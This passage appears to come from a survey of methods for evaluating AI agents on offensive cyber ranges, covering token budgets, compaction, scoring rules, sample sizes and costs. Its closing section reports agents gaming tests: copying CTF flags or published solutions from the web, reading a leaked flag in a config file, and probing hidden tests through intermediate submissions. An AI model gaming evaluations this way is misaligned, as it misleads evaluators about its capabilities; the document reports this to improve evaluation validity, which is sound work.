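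A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. This can end an attempt long before the token budget runs out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every turn adds 2,000 tokens to the agent's memory and that the window holds 200,000. The window is full after 100 turns. Because the model reads the whole memory again on every turn, it has by then processed

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) ≈ 10.1 million tokens.

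If the budget were 50 million tokens, the agent could not use the other 40 million unless the harness made room in the memory.

Context compaction frees space in the model's context window. When the context reaches a set size, the harness has the model summarise the earlier turns and replaces them with the summary. The agent can then continue for hundreds more turns with a rough account of what it has done. McFadyen and colleagues used Inspect's built-in version and set it to start at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models.

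A summary can still leave out a password the agent needs on a later host, while a shared record like Incalmo's would keep it. McFadyen and colleagues used compaction throughout, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit of a large budget depends on it.

### Success as a curve over the budget

In March 2026, AISI and the AI security company Irregular published an experiment on larger token and turn budgets. Each tested models released through November 2025 on a selection of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used compaction or a similar method. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did.

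AISI's success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

S(T) ≈ a + b × log₂(T)

Here S is the success rate, T is the token budget, and b is the gain each time the budget doubles. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 percentage points. Raising the budget from 25 to 50 million tokens gives the same gain as raising it from 2 to 4 million, but takes 25 million extra tokens per attempt instead of 2 million. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

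AISI states several limits to these findings. The findings come only from cyber tasks, and the experiment can't separate the harness's effect from the model's. The samples were large enough to show that success rises with the budget, but too small to estimate success rates precisely, so with more data the curves could shift and flatten at different points. Because the tasks are private, outsiders can't repeat the experiment on them.

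Evaluators don't need a separate experiment for every budget. They can run each attempt with a high limit and record when it succeeds. In simplified form, McFadyen and colleagues calculate the score at a smaller budget t as

C(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × 1[κᵢ ≤ t]

N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is the final score of attempt i, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. The last term is 1 if the agent reached that score within budget t and 0 otherwise. The method assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under the smaller limit. That may be wrong if the agent knows how much of its budget is left, as in *Agent in a Bottle*, where agents could check their remaining time and tokens.

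McFadyen and colleagues applied this method to seven benchmarks. Their main experiment tested six models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made five attempts at each task in each of two conditions. In one condition, the model was told whether each answer was correct and could try again. They also added AISI's existing data on 71 CTF tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and on "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million.

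The paper counts a model as still improving at 50 million tokens if its success rate rose by the equivalent of at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget over the last doubling. All ten models tested on the CTF tasks met this definition, but it is easy to meet. With 71 tasks and five attempts each, two extra successes among 355 attempts between 25 and 50 million tokens are enough. The tasks that AISI's models first solved at more than 10 million tokens are better evidence that the larger budget matters.

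On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the limit of its ability after few steps, and Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of them. Interpreting a plateau therefore requires knowing how many steps the model completed.

The far end of a curve is often based on fewer attempts than the start. In an earlier chart of progress on "The Last Ones", AISI had about 15 runs of Sonnet 4.5 up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. This change in the sample could partly cause a bend in the curve at 10 million.

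### Longer tasks and time horizons

A fixed budget is hardest on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later study, compares the length of a task for a skilled human with the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve it. The data cover 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The relationship has the form

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)ᵇ

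where b is between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and tasks that no agent solved could not contribute a value.

AISI's rounded examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These are only a rough guide, because they grow faster than the formula allows. Even with b equal to 1, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The general pattern is clearer in the data on "The Last Ones", a task that takes a human expert 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

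Evaluators often express a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given probability. To estimate an 80% time horizon, they fit a curve of success rate against human task length and find where it crosses 80%. A token limit can lower the estimate by ending attempts at long tasks that the model could have solved with more tokens.

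AISI estimated the time horizon for its narrow cyber tasks at different token budgets. For the best models, the 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. These horizons are for CTF tasks, so a 14-hour horizon does not mean that a model would complete a 14-hour network attack 80% of the time.

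The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had previously estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the year before the new study, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend 60% steeper than the earlier estimate would mean doubling about every 2.9 months, but this is only an illustration, because the earlier estimate covers a different period from the two new trends.

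Newer models gain more from a large budget mainly because they solve harder tasks and succeed at them more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models also needed fewer tokens for the cyber tasks they could solve. But AISI reported that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### One long attempt or several short ones

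An evaluator with 100 million tokens can use them for one attempt or for ten attempts of 10 million each. A long attempt gives the agent time to recover from mistakes and build on what it has found. Several short attempts help when the agent tends to commit early to a bad plan, because each new attempt may begin differently.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on their five non-cyber benchmarks. They kept the total budget fixed and measured how often at least one attempt succeeded. The table shows the average across models at each benchmark's largest budget.

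| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 67.3% | 70.1% |

Ten attempts helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where the agent has no computer to work on. On the other three, ten short attempts did better than one long one only near the largest budgets (5 to 10 million tokens in total on TerminalBench), when each attempt had enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from restarts, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short attempts than with one long one.

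No one in this study tested the choice between one long attempt and several short ones on cyber tasks. TerminalBench is the closest of the five to a cyber task, but a multi-host attack probably favours long attempts more strongly than it does, because the agent loses the hosts and passwords it has gained at every reset. AISI's result for "The Last Ones" also favours long attempts. No model completed that range with less than 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million each would have produced no complete attack.

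### When a larger budget does not help

An agent that runs out of tokens would not necessarily have succeeded with more. Seah and colleagues tested two unnamed models on Cybench and a simpler set of CTF tasks. One of them, "Model E", reached the token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but raising the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens hardly changed the success rate. The researchers conclude that Model E was using its tokens on unproductive approaches.

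Model F reached the same 2.5-million-token limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench attempts because it usually stopped much earlier. Both models seemed to gain little beyond about 1 million tokens. However, the experiment doubled the limit only once, and only for Model E on Cybench, so it does not rule out late successes at 50 million. The results fit AISI's observation that many models before November 2025 stopped improving early.

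Telling an agent why it failed can help more than giving it extra turns. While building its benchmark, *RangeFactory* retried 77 attacks that had failed because of mistakes in carrying them out. Agents succeeded in 14 (18%) when given only 100 more turns, and in 31 (40%) when also given a diagnosis of what had gone wrong. These agents already had recorded instructions for each step, so the percentages may differ for an agent working on its own.

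Outside cybersecurity, larger token budgets barely raise scores on some benchmarks. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from a typical 16,000 tokens to 10 million and gained 0.3 points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million also gained 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. An agent attacking a host usually finds out quickly whether a command worked, but an agent giving medical advice gets no such feedback. SWE-Bench Pro scores may have levelled off because the usual budget was already large.

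### What the limits in open toolkits can support

The public toolkits use different limits, and agents come close to them at different rates.

| Toolkit | Limit per attempt | Time agents used |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench | 75 minutes | 54 minutes in one attack on the Equifax-inspired network with Incalmo |
| *AgentCyberRange*, web applications | 150 steps and two hours | Averages of 25 to 75 minutes, depending on the system |
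| *AgentCyberRange*, internal networks | 500 steps and two hours | Averages of 81 to 111 minutes, depending on the system |
| *RangeFactory* | 300 turns and one hour | Medians of 19 to 64 minutes, depending on the model and network size |

A success under any of these limits is still evidence of ability, and the results can be used to compare models tested under the same conditions, as long as the conclusion mentions the limit. But the results don't show the most a model could do, and *AgentCyberRange* acknowledges that longer budgets might raise the success rates it reports.

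On internal networks, GLM-5.1's attempts averaged 111 of the 120 minutes allowed. If no attempt ran over the limit, at most about one in seven ended within the first hour. Many of the attempts therefore probably ran out of time, so GLM-5.1's low score is weak evidence about what it could do with more time. GPT-5.5 averaged 85 minutes, so the time limit probably affected it less.

The same two-hour limit could decide the result on a longer range. The fewest tokens any model has used to complete "The Last Ones" is 30 million. At the average rates in *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5 would use that many in about 68 minutes, while GLM-5.1 would take just over three hours. The limit would therefore stop GLM-5.1 before it reached 30 million tokens, even if it had the skill to finish.

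In *RangeFactory*, the one-hour limit seems to have mattered more than the turn limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often used the full hour in the largest networks but made a median of only 198 tool calls there, well below the 300-turn limit, so more time would be a fairer test of that model than more turns. GPT-5.6-Luna's median attempt took 27 minutes and 86 tool calls, so most of its attempts ended well before either limit. Raising the limits would probably help it little unless it also learned to continue for longer. The benchmark counts both running out of budget and stopping early as failures, so the success rate alone doesn't show this difference.

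On MHBench, the large gap between Claude Sonnet 4's results with and without Incalmo was measured with a limit of 75 minutes per attempt. The gap might narrow somewhat with more time, since the model could correct more of its faulty commands in the shell harness. Plotting success over time for both harnesses would test this better than a single longer limit.

### Cost per success

A higher limit raises the cost of every failed attempt, so evaluators need some way to decide when more budget is worth paying for. AISI describes a measure that Irregular proposed, cost per success:

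cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

The total includes failed attempts because someone who wants one success pays for those too. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model makes ten attempts at one task at a price of $1 per million tokens. One attempt succeeds after 2 million tokens, two after 4 million, four after 8 million and one after 40 million. The other two never succeed. Each attempt stops when it succeeds or reaches the limit.

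| Token limit | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | $20 | $20.00 |
| 4 million | 3 | $38 | $12.67 |
| 8 million | 7 | $66 | $9.43 |
| 40 million | 8 | $162 | $20.25 |

As the limit rises, the number of tokens used per success falls at first because a slightly higher limit allows several more attempts to finish. It then rises because three attempts continue for another 32 million tokens each and only one of them succeeds. AISI and Irregular found the same pattern on their difficult tasks.

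AISI suggests using the lowest point of the curve to choose a budget. This is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can miss part of a model's capability. In the example, a limit of 8 million tokens gives the lowest cost per success but excludes the success that came at 40 million. If that task represented a dangerous attack, an evaluator would want to know that spending more made the attack more likely to succeed. The measure is also undefined when there are no successes.

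Single attempts are still fairly cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid an average of around $10 per attempt, and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost for 1,000 turns was under $1 on easier tasks and about $20 on most hard ones, but approached $100 on some. The total grows because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

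### Deciding when to stop adding attempts

Evaluators can also save money by running fewer attempts. AISI has released a free tool for this called optstop, which works with Inspect. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, explains the method. After each set of results, the tool estimates the success rate and a credible interval, the range in which the true rate probably lies. It stops adding attempts when

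W = θ_U − θ_L < δ

where θ_U and θ_L are the upper and lower ends of the interval and δ is the width the evaluator will accept. With δ set to 0.05, the estimate is precise to about 2.5 percentage points either way. The tool applies this rule to single tasks and to whole groups of tasks. It can also stop when further results have almost ceased to narrow the interval. If neither condition applies, the evaluation runs to its planned end, as AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains.

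Stopping early is risky when successes are rare, because the next attempt might be the first to show a dangerous ability. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with δ, which makes it collect more data before stopping.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks and ten attempts per task. It would have cut the number of attempts by between 57% and 97%, while changing the scores by an average of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the tests used mathematics, question-answering and writing benchmarks, with no long agent runs or cyber tasks. Optstop would also remove fewer attempts from an evaluation that planned fewer to begin with. AISI often tests a range with only about ten attempts, far too few to estimate a success rate to within 2.5 points.

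Optstop also doesn't determine how long each attempt should be. It could give a very precise estimate of a model's success rate at 2.5 million tokens, even if the model would do much better at 50 million. AISI is separately working on a "minimum informative budget", which it would set by checking whether increasing the budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. An evaluator could use such a check to choose the token limit, then use optstop to decide how many attempts to run at that limit.

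## How should success be scored, and how many trials are enough?

The same trials can produce very different scores depending on how success is defined. Singer and colleagues ran Incalmo with Claude Sonnet 4 five times on each of MHBench's 40 networks, for a total of 200 trials. Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks if capturing one critical asset in one trial is enough, but on only 9 if it has to capture every critical asset.

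### MHBench's three scores

Let C be the set of critical assets in a network and Gₜ the set that the agent captures in trial t. MHBench scores each network in three ways:

Success = 1 if |Gₜ| ≥ 1 in at least one of the 5 trials, otherwise 0
Reliability = the number of trials in which |Gₜ| ≥ 1
TotalAcquisition = |G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ G₃ ∪ G₄ ∪ G₅| ÷ |C|

The vertical bars give the number of assets in a set. The symbol ∪ merges the sets, so an asset captured in two trials counts once.

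Success shows whether the agent can reach anything valuable in five trials. Reliability, divided by five, estimates its chance of doing so in a single trial. TotalAcquisition shows how much the five trials together expose. Suppose an agent copies data from 12 of the 48 databases in the Equifax-inspired network in its first trial, 12 others in its second, and none in the last three. Its Success is 1, its Reliability is 2 and its TotalAcquisition is 50%, although no single trial reached more than a quarter of the databases.

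The table applies four standards to the trials of Claude Sonnet 4 with Incalmo and with the shell harness.

| Standard for counting a network | Networks with Incalmo | Networks with the shell harness |
|---|---|---|
| At least one asset in any of five trials | 37 | 3 |
| At least one asset in every trial | 28 | 0 |
| At least half of the assets, all trials combined | 21 | 0 |
| Every asset, all trials combined | 9 | 0 |

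Incalmo is far ahead of the other harness by every standard, but claims about how dangerous the system is depend on which standard is used. The first row is the relevant one for a company that would suffer badly from losing any one server. The last row is closer to what matters for a company worried about losing its whole customer database, though it still combines five attempts.

### How "any of five" treats low success rates

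If an agent succeeds in a trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, then

P(at least one success in n trials) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

MHBench's Success test requires at least one success in five trials, so an agent that succeeds in 20% of trials passes with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. An agent that succeeds in 5% of trials passes about 23% of the time.

| Success rate per trial | 1 trial | 3 trials | 5 trials | 10 trials |
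|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

An agent that always succeeds and one that usually fails can thus get the same Success score. The score also rises with the number of trials even if the agent stays the same, so a score from five trials isn't comparable with one from three or ten. TotalAcquisition has the same problem. The share of trials that succeed doesn't, because extra trials make it more precise but don't tend to raise or lower it.

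A lenient "any of five" score is still useful because it approximates an attacker who loses little by failing and can try again. But a competent security team might close the route after the first failed attempt, and the single-trial rate would then be the better guide.

The table also shows that a short test can easily miss a rare success. An agent with a 5% success rate fails all five trials 77% of the time. An evaluator would need 59 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

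### pass@k as an average and as a maximum

Many benchmarks report "pass@k", which normally means the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *AgentCyberRange* uses the term for two different scores. Its "Pass@3 (Max)" counts a task as solved if any of three attempts solved it. Its "Pass@3 (Avg.)" is the average success rate over the three attempts, so it estimates the single-attempt success rate, Pass@1, using three attempts per task instead of one.

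The table gives all three for attacks inside a network, with the least information.

| System | Single attempt | Average of three | Any of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 12.2% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max with Qwen Code | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code | 9.8% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 17.1% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
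| Kimi-2.6 with Kimi Code | 12.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

Only GPT-5.5 keeps the same rank under every scoring method. Qwen-3.7-Max ranks second on the single attempt and third on the average, and ties with two other systems on the maximum. The percentages are out of 41 scored hosts, so Qwen led Opus 4.7 on the single attempt by 8 hosts to 5. The hosts aren't independent, because an agent that can't get past a range's entry point loses all the hosts behind it. With only eight ranges, a difference of three hosts is weak evidence.

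The row for Opus 4.7 leaves out its 12 refusals. Three attempts at each of eight ranges make 24 trials, so if all 12 refusals happened at this information level, its scores are based on half as many trials as the other models' scores. Counting those refusals as failures would then roughly halve its average.

Comparing an agent's average score per attempt with its combined score over several attempts shows whether it keeps solving the same tasks. GPT-5.5 found an average of 16.1% of the 110 web vulnerabilities per attempt. If it had a 16.1% chance of finding each one, it would find about 41% of them over three attempts. It found 28.2%, or 31 vulnerabilities, so some were much easier for it than others. *AgentCyberRange* reports that GPT-5.5 found 17 of the 31 in at least two attempts. Combined with the average, this implies that it found 5 in all three attempts, 12 in exactly two and 14 in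 only one. It never found the other 79. An attacker with one attempt could expect to find about 18 vulnerabilities, but could rely on far fewer specific ones being among them.

With more than k trials, an evaluator can estimate pass@k without running extra groups of k. If c of n trials succeeded,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of those attempts, and 231 of them include at least one completion, so its estimated pass@5 is 92%. A headline could accurately report either 30% or 92%.

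Some reports use both kinds of score. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on one group of tests rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. For another group, it reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. Part of the gap between 59% and 20 of 22 could come from the second score's more lenient rule. Readers need to know the number of attempts per challenge to interpret the 20 of 22 figure.

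### Partial credit

Scores based only on complete success are uninformative when every model fails. In preliminary tests for DeepRed, a benchmark of ten CTF challenges, no agent obtained the final flag in any challenge. Al-Kaswan and colleagues therefore divided each challenge into checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or gaining administrator rights. The score for a challenge is the share of its checkpoints that the agent reached:

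score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ) ÷ m

Here m is the number of checkpoints, and each c is 1 if the agent reached that checkpoint and 0 if it did not. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 35%, and the weakest of the ten models averaged 5%. The next four highest-scoring models scored between 20% and 22%, and their ranges over repeated runs overlapped, so the score separates the best and worst models but doesn't rank those in the middle.

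*RangeFactory* measures partial success with a score called "chain progress". For each run, the verifier finds the last of the three objectives reached in order and divides its position by three. The score is the average over all runs. Kimi-K3 scored 64.6% for chain progress and 55.7% for complete attacks. The extra 9 points come from runs that got part of the way. The difference matters more when Kimi-K3 has only the entry address and the objective, because a pass-or-fail score would then count the 31.2% of runs that got part of the way the same as the 53.7% that achieved nothing.

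For "The Last Ones", AISI reports the average number of steps completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's average combines three complete runs with seven incomplete ones. The complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, so the incomplete runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from its three complete runs.

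Counting every step equally also hides differences in difficulty. The Decoder describes the 32 steps as spread over four subnets and about 20 hosts. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, an average of 37.5 minutes per step, but some steps may take minutes and others hours. If six easy steps follow a hard one, a model that gets past the hard step gains seven steps. Evaluators could weight each step by the time an expert needs for it, although those times are uncertain.

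If an agent gets stuck on one step of a range with a fixed sequence, evaluators also can't measure it on the later steps. Singer and colleagues note that a badly executed exploit fails to take over a host and also keeps the agent from discovering weaknesses further along the route. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary computer network, but a newer checkpoint completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts. Evaluators can test a stuck model on the skills that later steps require by running extra trials that start past the obstacle, as long as they report those results separately.

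Partial credit also depends on the route the benchmark's author expected. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took their checkpoints from other people's published solutions, and each of their challenges has a single solution path. They acknowledge that a published solution may describe only one of several routes or merge several actions into one step. An agent that exploited another flaw instead of using a stolen password could lose credit for a checkpoint it never needed. They saw no such case when they read the logs, but they recommend separate checkpoint lists for challenges with several routes.

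Scoring only the final goal, as AISI does on Zero Energy, avoids this problem, but a failed attempt then yields little information. For example, readers can't tell from the number of times GPT-5.6 Sol failed whether it came close to succeeding.

### When a language model awards the credit

A program can check whether a marker file exists, but someone has to read the logs to decide whether an agent "recovered credentials". For DeepRed, one language model summarises the log and another compares the summary with the checkpoints. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested this method on 60 logs that people had also marked. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

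κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels two markers agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

The human markers had an average κ of 0.78 with one another, and the best pair of summariser and judge models reached 0.72 with the human markers. The researchers chose this pair from 12 combinations using the same 60 logs, so its agreement on new logs may be somewhat lower. The choice of summariser mattered most. κ was negative whenever Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, whichever model judged them. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that a poor summary can remove or distort the evidence before the judge sees it. An evaluator who uses automated marking should check it against human marking on the same kind of task and publish the level of agreement.

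### What ten attempts on one range can show

The table shows AISI's completion counts with 95% Wilson intervals. Each interval is a range of plausible values for the true completion rate, and the Wilson method works reasonably well for small samples.

| Model | Range | Completed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
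| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | "The Last Ones" | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

With p̂ as the observed rate, n as the number of attempts and z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and the first in three of ten, but the intervals overlap widely. Overlap alone doesn't settle whether two rates differ, so a direct test is better. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur if the 20 attempts, nine of them completions, were divided at random into two groups of ten. The two-sided p is about 0.37, so a gap this large would be common even if the checkpoints were equally good.

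The two checkpoints may still differ in ability, because ten attempts each would often miss a real difference. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. The newer checkpoint also did better on Cooling Tower, as it did on "The Last Ones", and was the only one of the two to complete it. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts there, pooling both ranges gives 3 completions in 20 attempts against 9 in 20, and p falls to about 0.08. This suggests that the newer checkpoint is better but isn't conclusive.

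The counts are even weaker evidence for comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, and they don't justify ranking either model above the other. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave AISI's first count for GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. AISI's later post reports 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. A difference of one completion could easily be chance.

But ten attempts are enough for some conclusions. One verified completion proves that a model can finish the range under the test conditions, and three make it unlikely that its true success rate is only 1% or 2%. The sample also supports AISI's claim of progress over earlier models. When Mythos Preview first completed "The Last Ones", six earlier models had made a total of 40 attempts with the same budget of up to 100 million tokens, and none had finished. If all 50 attempts had been equally likely to succeed,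 the chance that all three completions would come from Mythos Preview would be about 0.6%.

On Zero Energy, the difference between the models is so large that a small sample is enough to detect it. Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, Fisher's test comparing it with GPT-6.2 Astra would give a p-value of about 0.002.

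A model that succeeds in all 12 runs may still have a true success rate as low as 76%, the lower limit of the 95% Wilson interval. For GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in all 11 completed runs, the lower limit is 74%. An infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run. AISI was right not to count this against the model, but counting the run as a failure would reduce the lower limit to 65%. With so few runs, the rule for handling interrupted runs can change the result by several percentage points.

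Charts of these results often have a shaded band from the worst run to the best, as those in AISI's work and *AgentCyberRange* do. The band shows how much individual runs varied, but it isn't a confidence interval. A confidence interval narrows with more runs, whereas the band can only stay the same or widen, because a new run may set a new extreme.

### Many tasks or many trials?

A fixed number of trials can go to many tasks once each or to a few tasks many times. *RangeFactory* is at one extreme, with one trial per model on each of 1,148 ranges, and AISI's ten attempts on a single range are close to the other. If the tasks are a sample from a larger population, the standard error of the average success rate is

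SE = √(B/T + W/(T × k))

T is the number of tasks and k is the number of trials on each. B measures how much the true success rate varies between tasks, and W measures how much results vary between trials on the same task. More trials per task reduce only the uncertainty due to W, while more tasks reduce the uncertainty due to both B and W.

Take an invented model that succeeds 90% of the time on half of all networks and 10% of the time on the rest. Here B is 0.16 and W is 0.09. An evaluator with 200 trials could choose among these designs:

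| Networks | Trials on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 points |
| 40 | 5 | 6.7 points |
| 10 | 20 | 12.8 points |

For a fixed number of runs, running each network once gives the most precise average over many networks, but it can't show how consistent the model is on each one. A model that always succeeds on half of the networks and never on the others would score 50%, the same as one that succeeds half the time on every network. *RangeFactory* states that its results describe single-attempt success over the whole benchmark, not the variation within a task.

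The ranges also have to be different enough to count separately. Each attack chain appears in four networks, so the 1,148 ranges aren't all independent. If they were, the margin of error on Kimi-K3's 55.7% would be about 3 points. If the four copies always gave the same result, there would in effect be only 287 ranges, and the margin would be almost 6 points. The true margin is somewhere between the two. Kimi-K3's lead of 14.5 points over GLM-5.2 is convincing either way, but the 5-point gap between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is less certain. Comparing those two models range by range would be more precise, since both attempted the same ranges.

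A shortage of long tasks causes similar uncertainty in AISI's time horizons. Only six of its narrow cyber tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, so repeating them would add almost no information. AISI estimates the uncertainty by drawing tasks at random from its suite, then drawing runs at random for each task, and repeating this 1,000 times. The spread of the estimates reflects variation between tasks as well as between runs. It doesn't account for kinds of long task missing from the suite, and AISI notes that a larger sample could raise or lower its estimates.

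Running many trials on one range measures how reliably a model can attack that kind of network, and it also reveals rare successes. If someone builds a copy of a real company's network, the chance of a break-in on that network matters much more than the average over other networks.

### The cost of more trials

Cost usually determines how many trials evaluators run. Singer and colleagues estimated that testing every combination of system, model and network five times would cost up to $270,000 and take up to 937 days. Testing each combination once would cost up to $54,000 and take up to about 188 days, but the evaluators would lose the Reliability score. The researchers' main comparison, of Incalmo with the shell harness, needed only 400 trials, which would cost up to $6,000 and take up to 21 days at the same maximum cost and duration per trial.

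That comparison covers enough networks to support a general claim, and the five repetitions show where Incalmo is consistent. The results for other models and system variants are less reliable because those experiments cover at most ten networks, and a single lucky trial can add a network to the Success total.

Precise success rates are expensive to measure on long ranges. Help Net Security reports that a median run on Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. To estimate a success rate near 50% to within 10 points either way, an evaluator needs about 96 trials. At the median figures, that is about $16,000 and 62 days of running time for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $41,000 and 170 days for GPT-6 Astra. Running trials in parallel would save time but not money. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five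 hours* reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A budget based on one such run would be far too small.

Short tasks with cheaper models make repeated runs affordable. Al-Kaswan and colleagues put the cost of running their ten models once on each of ten CTF challenges at about $70, but they ran each combination only three times to limit time and cost. At that price, ten runs of each combination would cost about $700, less than two median runs of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy.

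## When does a high or low score fail to show what the model can do?

More trials reduce the effect of chance on a score, but they can't correct an error that affects every trial. If a task's flag is on a public website, an agent may find it in all ten attempts without attacking anything. If the target server doesn't start, even a capable agent will fail all ten. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) classify such errors by whether they make a model look more or less capable than it is. They read hundreds of agents' logs and compared their findings with reports from AISI, METR and other evaluators.

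### Finding the answer without solving the task

An agent with internet access can search for the published solution to a CTF task. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed its own past evaluations and found that GPT-5 had solved Cybench tasks this way three times and o3 once. It found no cases in the other models it checked, and it describes successful cheating as relatively rare on most of its benchmarks.

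*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) reports a much larger effect from adding web search to an existing agent. Across three models and 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, a gain of about 62 successes in 540 combinations of task and model. The logs contain 63 cases in which the agent copied a flag from an outside source and 8 in which it used a published solution, so copying could explain nearly all of the gain. However, this agent began every task with a web search, and one that searched only when it got stuck might have copied less.

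Blocking internet access doesn't prevent every leak. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag accidentally left in a configuration file. Scoring software can also leak information. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model used intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

### Contamination

Contamination has a similar effect but is harder to detect, because a model that saw the solution in training doesn't have to search for it. One way to look for contamination is to compare scores on old and new tasks. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live competitions with unpublished tasks. The agents solved 6.3% of those tasks, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. Contamination may explain part of the gap, but the live tasks may also have been harder.

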